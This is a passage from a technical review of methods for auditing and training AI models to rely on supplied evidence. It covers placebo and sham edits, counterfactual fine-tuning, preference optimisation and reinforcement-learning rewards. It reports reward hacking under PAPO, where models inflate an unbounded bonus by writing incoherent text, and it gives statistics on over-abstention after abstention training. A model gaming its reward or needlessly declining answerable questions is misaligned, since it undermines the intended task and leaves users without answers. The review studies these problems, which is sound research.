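As the table shows, the public models became better at following an event after Jin and colleagues had swapped its frames with an equally long block from elsewhere in the video. For the three models they trained for accuracy, the gains were smaller and the confidence intervals included zero.

A model can get better at following a moved event without its answers depending more on seeing the event. A moved event is still visible, so a better model can find it. When the event is blacked out, the model has only the rest of the video and its prior knowledge of where such events tend to fall, and these can support the annotated interval as well as they did before training.

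The tests also differ in that one regenerates the answer and the other scores a fixed one, but this doesn't seem to explain the contrast. When Jin and colleagues measured need with regenerated answers too, none of the public models showed a clear rise. VideoChat-R1 came closest, with a loss of correct answers 8.2 points larger than the original model's (interval −0.2 to 17.7).

### Showing that the audit can detect something

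A result near zero may mean that the model doesn't use the evidence or that the test is too weak to detect that it does. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) proposes an audit for scientific discoveries by AI agents. Nothing built for the paper passed, which it initially treated as a sign that the audit was strict. It then points out that an audit unable to detect anything would have produced the same table. The remedy is a positive control, a case with a known effect that goes through the same procedure.

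Shao uses FEVER as a positive control for the shuffle test. The large falls there show that shuffling can lower a model's score, so a near-zero fall on another dataset can't be explained by a test that never has any effect. Jin and colleagues' own trained models are the positive control for the video audit, because most of them reached a Γ of about 1 to 2. The method also works on documents. With slides instead of frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.00 nats per token when the relevant slides were masked and 0.00 when the same number of other slides were masked.

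These are all large effects, and an audit that detects a large effect can still miss a small one. The planted line that Brilli and Georgila used had this weakness. Positive controls with progressively weaker effects would show how small an effect the audit can detect.

Brilli and Georgila also recommend stating how large an effect a null result could have missed. On their 96 questions about biology papers, hiding names changed no scores when the passage was intact, and they conclude that the true drop in scores is at most 3.1 points. If hiding names really changed 3.1% of results, a sample of 96 would show no change only about 5% of the time. With 21 questions and no changes, the same calculation would give a limit of about 13 points.

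They add that a placebo should replace signal, not noise, a condition that their clinical dossier did not meet.

### Asking about a different event

A high ψ could mean that the model detects damage at the times named in the answer, whatever the question is. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues used videos with two annotated events, A and B. They first asked about A and measured how much more the log-probability of A's interval fell when they blacked out A than when they blacked out B. Then they asked about B and repeated the test, still scoring A's interval. Changing the question should make no difference if the model reacts only to the position of the damage, but if it uses the question to decide which frames matter, hiding B should now lower the log-probability more.

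The table shows how training changed this contrast, in nats per token.

| Model | Question about A | Question about B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to depend on the event | +1.59 | −1.27 |
| VideoChat-R1, trained the same way | +1.40 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The sign of the contrast reversed for the first model, so the evidence it depended on changed with the question. The same happened in ten of the eleven models trained this way from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1. Rewording the question about A left the contrast almost unchanged, as it should.

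Hiding B lowers the score of A's interval, even though that interval is a wrong answer to a question about B. This is probably because much of the score comes from the tokens that open an answer, and a model that can't find B is more likely to decline to answer. VideoChat-R1's format doesn't allow it to decline, which may partly explain why its contrast shrank without reversing. Jin and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that these models respond to the position of the edit as well as to the question.

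### Sham edits

When a researcher regenerates answers, some will change simply because the system ran again. A sham edit measures how often this happens by repeating every step of the test with the evidence intact.

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, tested an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent selects a few stretches of video, a vision model describes them, and a language model answers from the descriptions. In the destructive condition, they scrambled the image structure of the selected frames but kept their number, order and timing. In the sham condition, they passed the same frames through the system unscrambled. They ran each condition three times per question.

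| What they repeated | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only the final answering step | 17.7% |
| The description and the answer, with intact frames (sham) | 34.6% |
| The description and the answer, with scrambled frames | 63.9% |

Without the sham, almost two thirds of the answers would have appeared to depend on the frames. The effect of scrambling was 29.3 points, the difference between the last two rows.

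A sham controls for the randomness of rerunning the system, but it contains no damaged frames, so it can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of scrambled images looking strange. A placebo controls for that strangeness. An audit that regenerates answers from a system with random steps needs both controls. An audit that scores a fixed answer has much less randomness to correct for, because the model writes nothing new.

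#### Averages and single questions

The 29.3-point average was stable across three independent runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but the scores for single questions were not. If d is the chance that an answer changes after scrambling, s the chance that it changes in the sham, and k the number of runs per condition, then the variance of a question's score is

[d(1 − d) + s(1 − s)] ÷ k

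For a question with the average rates, this gives a standard deviation of 39 points with three runs, which is larger than the effect, and still 21 points with ten runs. The scores from two independent runs had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.59.

AlHamidi and colleagues also tried using the scores to find answers worth reconsidering. They sent a second model the 538 questions where scrambling had changed the answer no more often than the sham had, and overall accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Sending it random sets of 538 questions instead raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and 3.3 was within the normal range for those sets. An audit like this can therefore describe a system fairly well, but with so few runs it is weak evidence about any one answer.

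### What a placebo cannot fix

To edit the evidence, an auditor has to know where it is. Jin and colleagues used annotated intervals, and moderate errors in these did little harm. For a model that scored 1.62 with the original boundaries, Γ stayed between 1.10 and 1.74 when they moved the boundaries of the edited window by 10% of the event's length. Annotations that miss some of the evidence are a bigger problem. AlHamidi and colleagues found that 293 of their agent's 568 correct answers came from stretches of video that did not overlap the annotated interval. Scrambling those stretches still changed the answers 32.5 points more often than the sham did. The stretches may have held useful material that the annotators had not marked, or the agent may have been reacting to the scrambled images.

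AlHamidi and colleagues need no annotations because they edit whatever the agent retrieved. But with this method, a low score doesn't show that the answer is independent of the video, because the agent may have other sources, such as earlier tool outputs.

The placebo region can also contain relevant content. If one of the four "unrelated" passages in the PayPal prompt mentioned that Lores was leaving HP, deleting it would lower the score, and the subtraction would understate the model's dependence on its evidence. Jin and colleagues choose placebo frames by position alone, so these can include another event or a useful clue. However, they checked the frames just before and after each event and found that training had barely increased the model's dependence on them.

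A placebo edit can also help the model. Blacking out frames outside the event raised the original video model's accuracy from 48.9% to 54.3%, probably because this left fewer places where the event could be. A positive ψ may therefore include a small gain from the placebo as well as a loss from removing the evidence. Comparing ψ before and after training removes this gain only if both versions of the model benefit equally. The gain should be largest for long events, since a placebo as long as the event may leave little else visible. If an event fills more than half of the video, a placebo of equal length doesn't fit.

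### When the two kinds of score disagree

Fixed-answer scores and regenerated answers usually lead to the same conclusion, but not always. After supervised fine-tuning, Γ was −0.09, which counts as no change. But when answers were regenerated with the event blacked out, the fine-tuned model lost 54% of the correct answers it gave under the placebo, while the original model lost 69%. By this measure, fine-tuning had made the event less necessary. This is partly because the original model sometimes declined to answer when the event was blacked out, whereas the fine-tuned model always gave an interval and was sometimes right by luck.

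A model can also have a low Γ and still depend on the event. One of the models trained to depend on the event had a Γ of 1.62 in its usual answer format but only 0.10 in VideoChat-R1's format. Most of its Γ in the usual format came from the tokens that open and close an answer, which VideoChat-R1's format supplies automatically. When the model regenerated its answers in VideoChat-R1's format, blacking out the event still lowered its accuracy by 15 points more than the placebo did, relative to the original model.

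Refusals can also hide an effect in regenerated answers. With one rewording of the instruction, another seed of that model declined most questions even when the video was intact, so blacking out the event made no measurable difference. When Jin and colleagues forced it to give an interval, blacking out the event had an effect 22 points larger than the placebo edit did, again relative to the original model. Neither the score that allows refusals nor the one that forces an answer is correct in general.

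The choice of test often depends on how much access the researcher has to the model. The fixed-answer score requires the log-probability of an answer that the researcher supplies, which commercial services often don't provide. AlHamidi and colleagues designed their test for such systems, so it needs only the retrieved evidence and the final answers.

### An audit protocol

1. Choose the questions before looking at any results. Score only those that the model answers correctly with the evidence intact, and report how many there are.
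2. Mark all the evidence for each question, including passages that repeat it. Read the possible placebo material and exclude anything that would help with the answer.
3. Edit the evidence, then apply the same operation to the same amount of other material in at least three places. Repeat with a second kind of edit, such as replacement instead of deletion.
4. Score the fixed answer if the system allows it, and regenerate answers as well. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
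5. Report the evidence drop and the placebo drop next to their difference.
6. Run a sham on a small pilot sample to see how often answers change by themselves, and use the result to set the number of runs.
7. To compare training methods, train at least two seeds and audit them against each other with the same prompt. Treat any smaller difference between methods as noise.
8. Add positive controls with strong and weak effects, and state the smallest effect that the audit could have detected.
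9. Ask about different evidence in the same input, and check that the dependence moves with the question.
10. Repeat the main comparison on new questions and with a reworded prompt. Draw conclusions about the system, and judge single answers only after many more runs.

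## Fine-tuning on examples with the evidence removed or changed

Researchers can also use these edits to make training data. The basic method pairs each example with a copy whose evidence is missing or altered, and labels the copy with the answer the model should give after the change. Hase and colleagues also trained on shortened texts, but they kept the original labels because they wanted the model to tolerate gaps.

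Suppose a model has to judge the claim "Enrique Lores runs PayPal" from the press release. The table shows four possible training copies.

| Training copy | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Press release intact | Supported |
| Every sentence about the new chief executive removed | Not enough information |
| "Enrique Lores" replaced throughout with an invented name | Refuted |
| The same number of other sentences removed | Supported |

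A model that answers from memory would get the two middle copies wrong. The last copy is a placebo edit, without which a model could learn to abstain whenever text seems to be missing.

### Copies edited by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews until the sentiment was reversed, changing as little else as possible, and to edit SNLI premises and hypotheses in the same way. A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of revised ones. Training on both original and revised reviews raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. The edits also removed cues from SNLI, so a classifier that read only the hypotheses did hardly better than chance when trained on the combined data.

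Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding ordinary examples improved performance on new data as much as adding a similar number of edited ones. The edited examples could also make models less robust to difficult cases. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to a lack of variety in the edits. For example, if editors reverse the opinion in reviews mainly by changing adjectives, a model can learn to rely on adjectives and neglect other signs of the writer's opinion.

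### Removing a model's own citations

Fact-checking suits this approach well because its datasets already have a label for insufficient evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a test and a training method for fact-checking models. In the test, FAE (Fact Ablated Evaluation), a model reads a claim and a set of sentences, chooses "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences that justify its choice. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds.

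Let a₀ be the model's accuracy with the full text, and a₁ to a₄ its accuracies in the four later rounds, always measured against the original label. The three scores, which the paper reports as percentages, are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄ ÷ a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) ÷ 4

High values are good for all three, although the names of the last two suggest otherwise. The ideal offset doesn't adjust for initial accuracy, so a model that is usually wrong from the start also gets a high value.

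The training method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses the first two copies in the table above. One keeps the full text and has the correct label and evidence as its target. The other lacks the annotated evidence, and its target is "not enough information" with no citations. The loss adds a term for each:

loss = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, full text) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | claim, text without the evidence)

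Suppose two models both give the correct label and citations a probability of 0.90 when they read the press release. When the sentences about Lores are removed, the first model gives "not enough information" a probability of 0.80 and the second gives it 0.10. Standard fine-tuning uses only the first term, so both models have a loss of 0.11. With both terms, the losses are 0.33 and 2.41, and training pushes the second model to abstain when those sentences are missing.

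Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FEVER in both ways and tested the results on FEVER and three other sets of claims.

| Test set | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, REAL | Immediate sensitivity, standard | Immediate sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 | 95.66 | 10.75 | 99.06 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 90.04 | 89.39 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 84.45 | 74.86 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
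| Check-COVID (COVID-19 claims) | 87.91 | 88.90 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

On FEVER, the two models were almost equally accurate with the full text. After the first deletion, the standard model still gave the original label for about 86% of claims, while the REAL model did so for about 1%.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of baseline. Deng and colleagues excluded all claims originally labeled "not enough information", so standard fine-tuning included no cases where the model should abstain. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had an immediate sensitivity of 43.79 on FEVER, so standard fine-tuning made it much less responsive. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) suggests another reason for such a decline, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuning a model on answers it has already learned makes it rely more on memory.

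The standard model still gave a label because it never abstained, but to get the label right so often, it needed prior knowledge, cues in the claim, or evidence it had not cited. A baseline trained on claims with naturally insufficient evidence would show how much of REAL's advantage comes from the paired copies and how much comes from having any examples of abstention.

### Incomplete labels and lost accuracy

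The second term of the loss assumes that the annotators marked all the evidence, but FEVER's annotators often missed some. If the "removed" copy still contains a sentence that supports or refutes the claim, REAL trains the model to abstain despite good evidence. Training on the intact copy also teaches the model to leave that sentence out of its citations.

To repair the labels, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct search each text for evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them selected. This raised label accuracy by one to two points on FEVER and SciFact and by about five on Check-COVID. On Climate-FEVER, it greatly improved the choice of citations, but label accuracy fell from 77.40% to 74.86%.

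The repair did not recover the accuracy that REAL lost on Climate-FEVER. A model trained on the repaired labels without the copies that had their evidence removed scored 84.79%, which suggests that training on those copies causes the loss. Deng and colleagues write that better grounding does not reduce accuracy, but they base this on a comparison with models that were not fine-tuned for the task. REAL scored almost ten points lower than standard fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER.

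The paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers became abstentions. Many probably did, since REAL trains the model to abstain on half of its examples. Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, because Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources instead of a coherent document. The test counts every abstention on the full text as an error, which favours a model that always guesses.

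### What the near-perfect scores leave open

FAE has no placebo edit, as Deng and colleagues never remove the same number of uncited sentences to check that the model keeps its answer. The training data lacks this control too. Every full text has a definite label and every shortened one is labeled "not enough information", so a model could do well by detecting that text has been removed. The paper's sample prompt numbers the sentences, and if the remaining ones keep their numbers after a deletion, the gap would be easy to detect. A break in the text could also reveal the deletion, though this is less likely with Climate-FEVER, whose sentences don't form a continuous text.

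The citation figures give another reason for caution. On Climate-FEVER, the version of REAL without repaired labels cited only 29.49% of the sentences marked as evidence. Deleting its citations therefore left about 70% of the marked evidence in place, yet its immediate sensitivity was 93.30. The remaining sentences may have been too weak individually, or the model may not have recognised them as evidence. It may also have reacted to the deletion itself. FAE counts the abstention as a success in all these cases, even if the remaining text still supports the claim.

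The same problem may make the standard model look worse than it is. On Climate-FEVER it cited 32.89% of the marked evidence, so keeping its answer after the first deletion was often reasonable. On FEVER it cited 85.10%, so its low sensitivity there is a stronger sign of a flaw.

Deng and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. As they removed evidence, the untuned Llama model's activations moved towards those it had when judging the claim with no document. After REAL training they moved less, although the difference was unclear on Climate-FEVER. This fits the idea that the trained model relies less on memory. But a model about to abstain would probably have different activations from one about to answer, whether it was abstaining because evidence was missing or just because the text was shorter.

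#### When irrelevant regions work as well

Research on answering questions about images shows why a training method needs this kind of control. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that trained models to be more sensitive to the image regions people had marked as relevant. Both had improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions so that guessing from the question alone fails. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions.

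| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The marked regions were not needed for the gain. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training objective simply disrupted what the model had learned about common answers. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points on the training questions and also fell on a related dataset where the common answers stayed the same. They then added a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

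The human marks had only a small effect on which regions influenced the models' answers. Even with the correct regions, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

REAL differs in that it changed the intended behaviour as well as accuracy. But Deng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on copies with random sentences removed. If that model also abstained when its cited evidence was removed, the choice of which sentences to remove in training would matter less than training the model to abstain.

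### Pairing the same question with both kinds of text

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can learn the wrong cue. Its benchmark pairs each question with one text that answers it and an edited text that doesn't. Over-answering is the share of questions a model answers when given the edited text, and over-abstention is the share it declines to answer when given the text that contains the answer. Although the prompt told models to use only the text, over-answering was clearly the more common error in 35 of 39 models.

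They then trained models on different mixtures of the data, using reinforcement learning instead of fixed target answers. They kept the rewards the same and varied only the examples. In two of the mixtures, all the sufficient texts came from one type of question and all the insufficient texts from another. Multi-hop questions need facts from several passages, and single-hop questions need only one. The table gives the error rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

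| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both texts for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

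With mismatched data, the model learned to answer one type of question and decline the other, largely regardless of the text. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B. Pairing each question with both texts removes question type as a cue, as do REAL's copies. But for the single-hop questions, another language model rewrote only the insufficient texts, so traces of rewriting could still indicate when to abstain.

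The proportion of sufficient to insufficient texts in the training data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on sufficient texts, both Llama models they tested answered every question whose text was insufficient. When they trained only on insufficient texts, the models abstained so often that none of them answered any question correctly from its sufficient text while abstaining on its insufficient one. Results were best near an even mixture, which REAL uses.

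### Preferring the document's answer to a true one

Training on altered evidence can also teach a model to follow a document that contradicts its memory. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this by substituting entities in the text and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one example, the question is who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The altered text makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. The preferred response uses this text to reach the answer "Željko Komšić", while the rejected response uses the real facts to reach "Charles III".

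They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let G be the rise in a response's log-probability since the start of training. Then

loss = −log σ(β × (G_preferred − G_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Training can therefore reduce it by making the true answer less probable, as well as by making the document's answer more probable.

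On questions with one altered fact, Qwen2-7B gave the document's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% after. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the figure only to 24.8%. *SFAD* (2026) found a similar contrast on 200 held-out conflicts, where models stayed close to their prior knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning but not after DPO. In that test, training on more finely targeted edits worked better than training on the data from Bi and colleagues. But REAL shows that ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the weak fine-tuning results above may partly reflect how those baselines were trained.

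#### Preferring the truth to the document

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) trains the opposite preference, for keeping a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint. Sun and colleagues tested each question four ways: with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.2-3B.

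| Training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| DPO on all four conditions equally | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

After training on misleading hints alone, one model scored 14.5 points lower with a correct hint than with none, apparently because it had learned to move away from whatever a hint suggested. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.7 points on correct hints. The balanced method, SCOPE, avoided this loss in both models.

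But the balanced pairs don't require a model to use its context. Sun and colleagues build them from questions that the model already answers correctly on its own, and the preferred response is the same in all four conditions, so a model that ignored every hint could satisfy them all. Compared with no hint, a correct hint helped by 9.0 points before this training and 8.0 after it. SCOPE therefore preserved most of the model's use of helpful context but did not increase it. SCOPE also doesn't train the model to accept a document that corrects an outdated memory, such as a press release naming a new chief executive.

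*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found a similar side effect when text and an image of a passage disagreed. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the factual answer over one from an altered passage shown as an image. This made the model less likely to follow the image in one input order, but strengthened its preference for text in the other.

Bi and colleagues' pairs always reward the document's answer, while Sun and colleagues' pairs always reward the true one. Neither set can teach a model to choose between the document and its own memory based on how reliable the source is. That would require some examples where the model should follow the document and others where it should rely on memory, with information in the prompt that distinguishes the two.

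### Needless abstention and suppressed knowledge

Training models to abstain is most justified where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, and that abstaining does no harm. Under those assumptions alone, a system could do best by never answering, so they also measure coverage, the share of cases in which the system commits to an answer. In practice, abstaining does some harm too. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as an abstention, a system should abstain only when its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

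Abstention training can make a model abstain when it should answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on the paired data substantially reduced over-answering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but over-abstention on unaltered texts from Bi and colleagues' dataset rose from 3.8% to 9.1%. That increase may be acceptable in a medical fact-checker but annoying in a general assistant.

Models can decline too many questions even without such training. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models ten irrelevant passages and found that they often declined questions they could answer correctly without any passages. R-tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, made this worse. Training helped when the prompts included both useful and irrelevant passages and the target was a refusal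 only when neither the passages nor the model's memory held the answer. But better refusals did not always raise overall accuracy.

REAL's targets do not depend on what the model can answer from memory. This suits a prompt that restricts the model to the supplied text, as Deng and colleagues' prompt does. But a model trained on these targets may also withhold an answer from memory when a user allows one.

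Tests of general ability are only partly reassuring. Bi and colleagues report no loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 34.9% to 31.0% after training on paired texts, although they conclude that the training does not affect general capabilities. The MMLU-Pro scores they report for two Llama models changed by less than one point. None of these tests measures whether a model still gives a particular fact that it has learned to withhold.

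A more direct test would be to ask the trained model about the same claims without a document and tell it to use general knowledge. Deng and colleagues ran such prompts to record activations, but did not report the accuracy of the answers. Training could also include both instructions, teaching the model to abstain when told to use only the text and to give the remembered answer when allowed to use memory.

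## Reinforcement learning rewards for using evidence

Fine-tuning gives the model a target text to imitate or prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program scores them, usually only on whether the final answer is correct. Most of the work below builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. If a response's reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

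advantage = (R − average R in the group) ÷ standard deviation of R in the group

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in responses with a negative advantage. Suppose a model with the PayPal press release in its prompt answers the question about the former head of HP four times. In one response, it quotes the press release and names Lores. In another, it reasons that few people have run HP and also names Lores. The other two responses are wrong. The correct responses each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training reinforces the guess as much as the answer based on the press release. If all four responses name Lores, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

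Across many questions, reading the evidence still earns more reward than guessing, because guesses are wrong more often. But reading adds no reward when prior knowledge is enough to answer the question. This may be why reinforcement learning made the video models that Jin and colleagues audited more accurate without making them measurably more dependent on the event in the video.

Several methods therefore add a score that compares the model's probabilities with and without the evidence. SelfCite used this kind of score to choose citations, but the methods below apply it to the reasoning or the answer.

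### PAPO: a gap with no upper limit

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on questions about images and sorted 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. Their method, PAPO, blacks out a random 60% of the small square patches that make up the image and compares the probability of the model's response o under the two versions:

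r = p(o | q, full image) ÷ p(o | q, masked image)

bonus = γ × (r − ln r − 1)

The weight γ is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The bracketed term is zero when masking makes no difference. In the first example, the reading model's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.15, so r is 6 and the bracketed term is 3.21. For the remembering model, the term is 0.002. The term is also positive when masking makes a response more probable (0.96 if r is one sixth), so the bonus rewards a change in either direction.

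Wang and colleagues present the bracket as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs with the full and the masked image. The usual estimator uses the inverse ratio and grows only with the logarithm of r. The printed formula grows linearly with r, so it gives a much larger reward for large gaps between the two outputs.

A model can increase r by making its response more probable with the full image or less probable with the masked image. The first probability can't exceed 1, but the second can keep falling towards 0, which raises r without limit. Cutting the masked probability from 0.15 to 0.0015 raises r from 6 to 600, although the model reads the full image no better than before. The bonus is part of the function that training maximises, so training directly adjusts both probabilities.

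With γ at 0.02 and no further restraint, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Its responses often began with relevant content and then filled up with unrelated words and numbers. The gap between the two versions of the image varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with plain GRPO, which suggests that the model had learned to produce large gaps by writing unpredictable text. A 3-billion-parameter model did not collapse at 0.02 but did at 0.04, where its average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. Blacking out the whole image sped up the collapse.

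The remedy uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Wang and colleagues found that entropy rose during collapse with both the full and the masked image, so they penalise it in both cases. The full-image penalty discourages rambling. The masked-image penalty removes one easy way to widen the gap, spreading probability thinly over everything except the response. In their tests, the masked-image penalty alone delayed the collapse, while the full-image penalty alone prevented it. Using both also prevented it and gave the best accuracy, but at a weight of 0.04 the two together failed to prevent collapse.

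The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. The table gives average accuracy over nine test sets for the larger model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Training method | Without PAPO's bonus | With PAPO's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
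| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% |

The last two rows compare the same PAPO model with different baselines. The largest gain PAPO reports, a relative improvement of 17.5%, comes from the third row, where the DAPO baseline had collapsed. Against the stronger baselines, the bonus adds 0.2 to 0.9 points. In the first row, one counting benchmark accounts for about three fifths of the gain. The smaller model benefited more, gaining 3.0 points over GRPO without the drift penalty.

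### CIPO: scoring a search agent's next step

A search agent receives its evidence in separate pieces, so a program can test what the agent does with each one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, are concerned with agents that settle on an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. Their method, CIPO, looks at the step after each search. If E is the retrieved text, h everything before it, and a the agent's next reasoning and search query, with m tokens in total, then

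score = [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E hidden)] ÷ m

To hide E, the program stops the tokens of the next step from attending to it and leaves everything else in place.

Suppose an agent is asked for the founding date of the company that PayPal's chief executive used to run. Its first search returns the press release, and it then searches for HP's founding date. If it gives each token of that step a probability of 0.8 with the press release and 0.4 without it, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that already knew about Lores might give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, for a score of about 0.03.

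Unlike PAPO's bonus, CIPO's evidence score stays fixed while the model updates. Training can make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, but it doesn't directly change the probability computed with the evidence hidden. CIPO standardises the evidence scores and the outcome rewards separately within each group of runs, then gives each turn the sum of its own score and all later ones. According to the printed formulas, the score for a step that uses a search result goes to the turn that ran the search and the turns before it, not to the step itself. If the code does the same, CIPO mainly teaches agents to run searches whose results will change what they do next.

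The ablation results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show why the evidence score has to be combined with the outcome reward. The middle columns give the share of runs in which an AI judge found that the reasoning relied on retrieved text that supported the correct answer or on text that didn't help.

| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
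| Evidence score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

The evidence score rises with any influence from the retrieved text, so an agent that follows an irrelevant passage can score as well as one that follows the right passage. The outcome reward corrects this when the irrelevant passage leads to a wrong answer.

The outcome-only baseline is weak, however. Its results are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for Search-R1, an earlier search agent. In another comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary GRPO and got an average F1 of 0.429, level with training on the evidence score alone. The combination still beat the GRPO run by 7.5 points. But they give no evidence-use figures for that run, so part of the rise in evidence use from 21.9% to 48.5% may come from the choice of baseline.

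They also ran the kind of control that had shown HINT and SCR to work just as well with irrelevant image regions. On the 3-billion-parameter model, they replaced the retrieved text in the score with a random stretch of context of equal length and kept the outcome reward. The resulting model had an average F1 of 0.382, compared with 0.456 for CIPO, and used irrelevant evidence about as often as supporting evidence (34.5% and 35.0%). CIPO's results therefore depend on which text the program hides. Hiding only the passages that support the answer, which requires annotations, gave an F1 of 0.448, so the annotations brought no benefit.

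### Evidence-RL: comparing the evidence with other regions

A random-text control like that one shows that a training method needs the right evidence, but the score of an individual response may still include a reaction to the edit. *Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a placebo into the reward itself. For an answer y to a question about an image, the program hides a region and records

s(region) = log p(y | q, full image) − log p(y | q, image with the region hidden)

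It does this for the region that should contain the evidence and for three others of the same area that barely overlap it. The margin is

m = tanh{[s(evidence) − mean of s(others)] ÷ [standard deviation of s(others) + ε]}

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward combines this margin with a score R for correctness:

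reward = R × g(m) + 0.10 × m

g(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(m ÷ 0.2)]

A wrong answer therefore gets very little reward, even if it depends heavily on the evidence. A correct answer gets about half the reward if the evidence affects it no more than the other regions do.

Suppose hiding the other three regions lowers the log-probability by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. The table shows what happens for different effects of hiding the evidence region.

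| Fall when the evidence is hidden (nats) | Margin m | Share of the correctness reward, g(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
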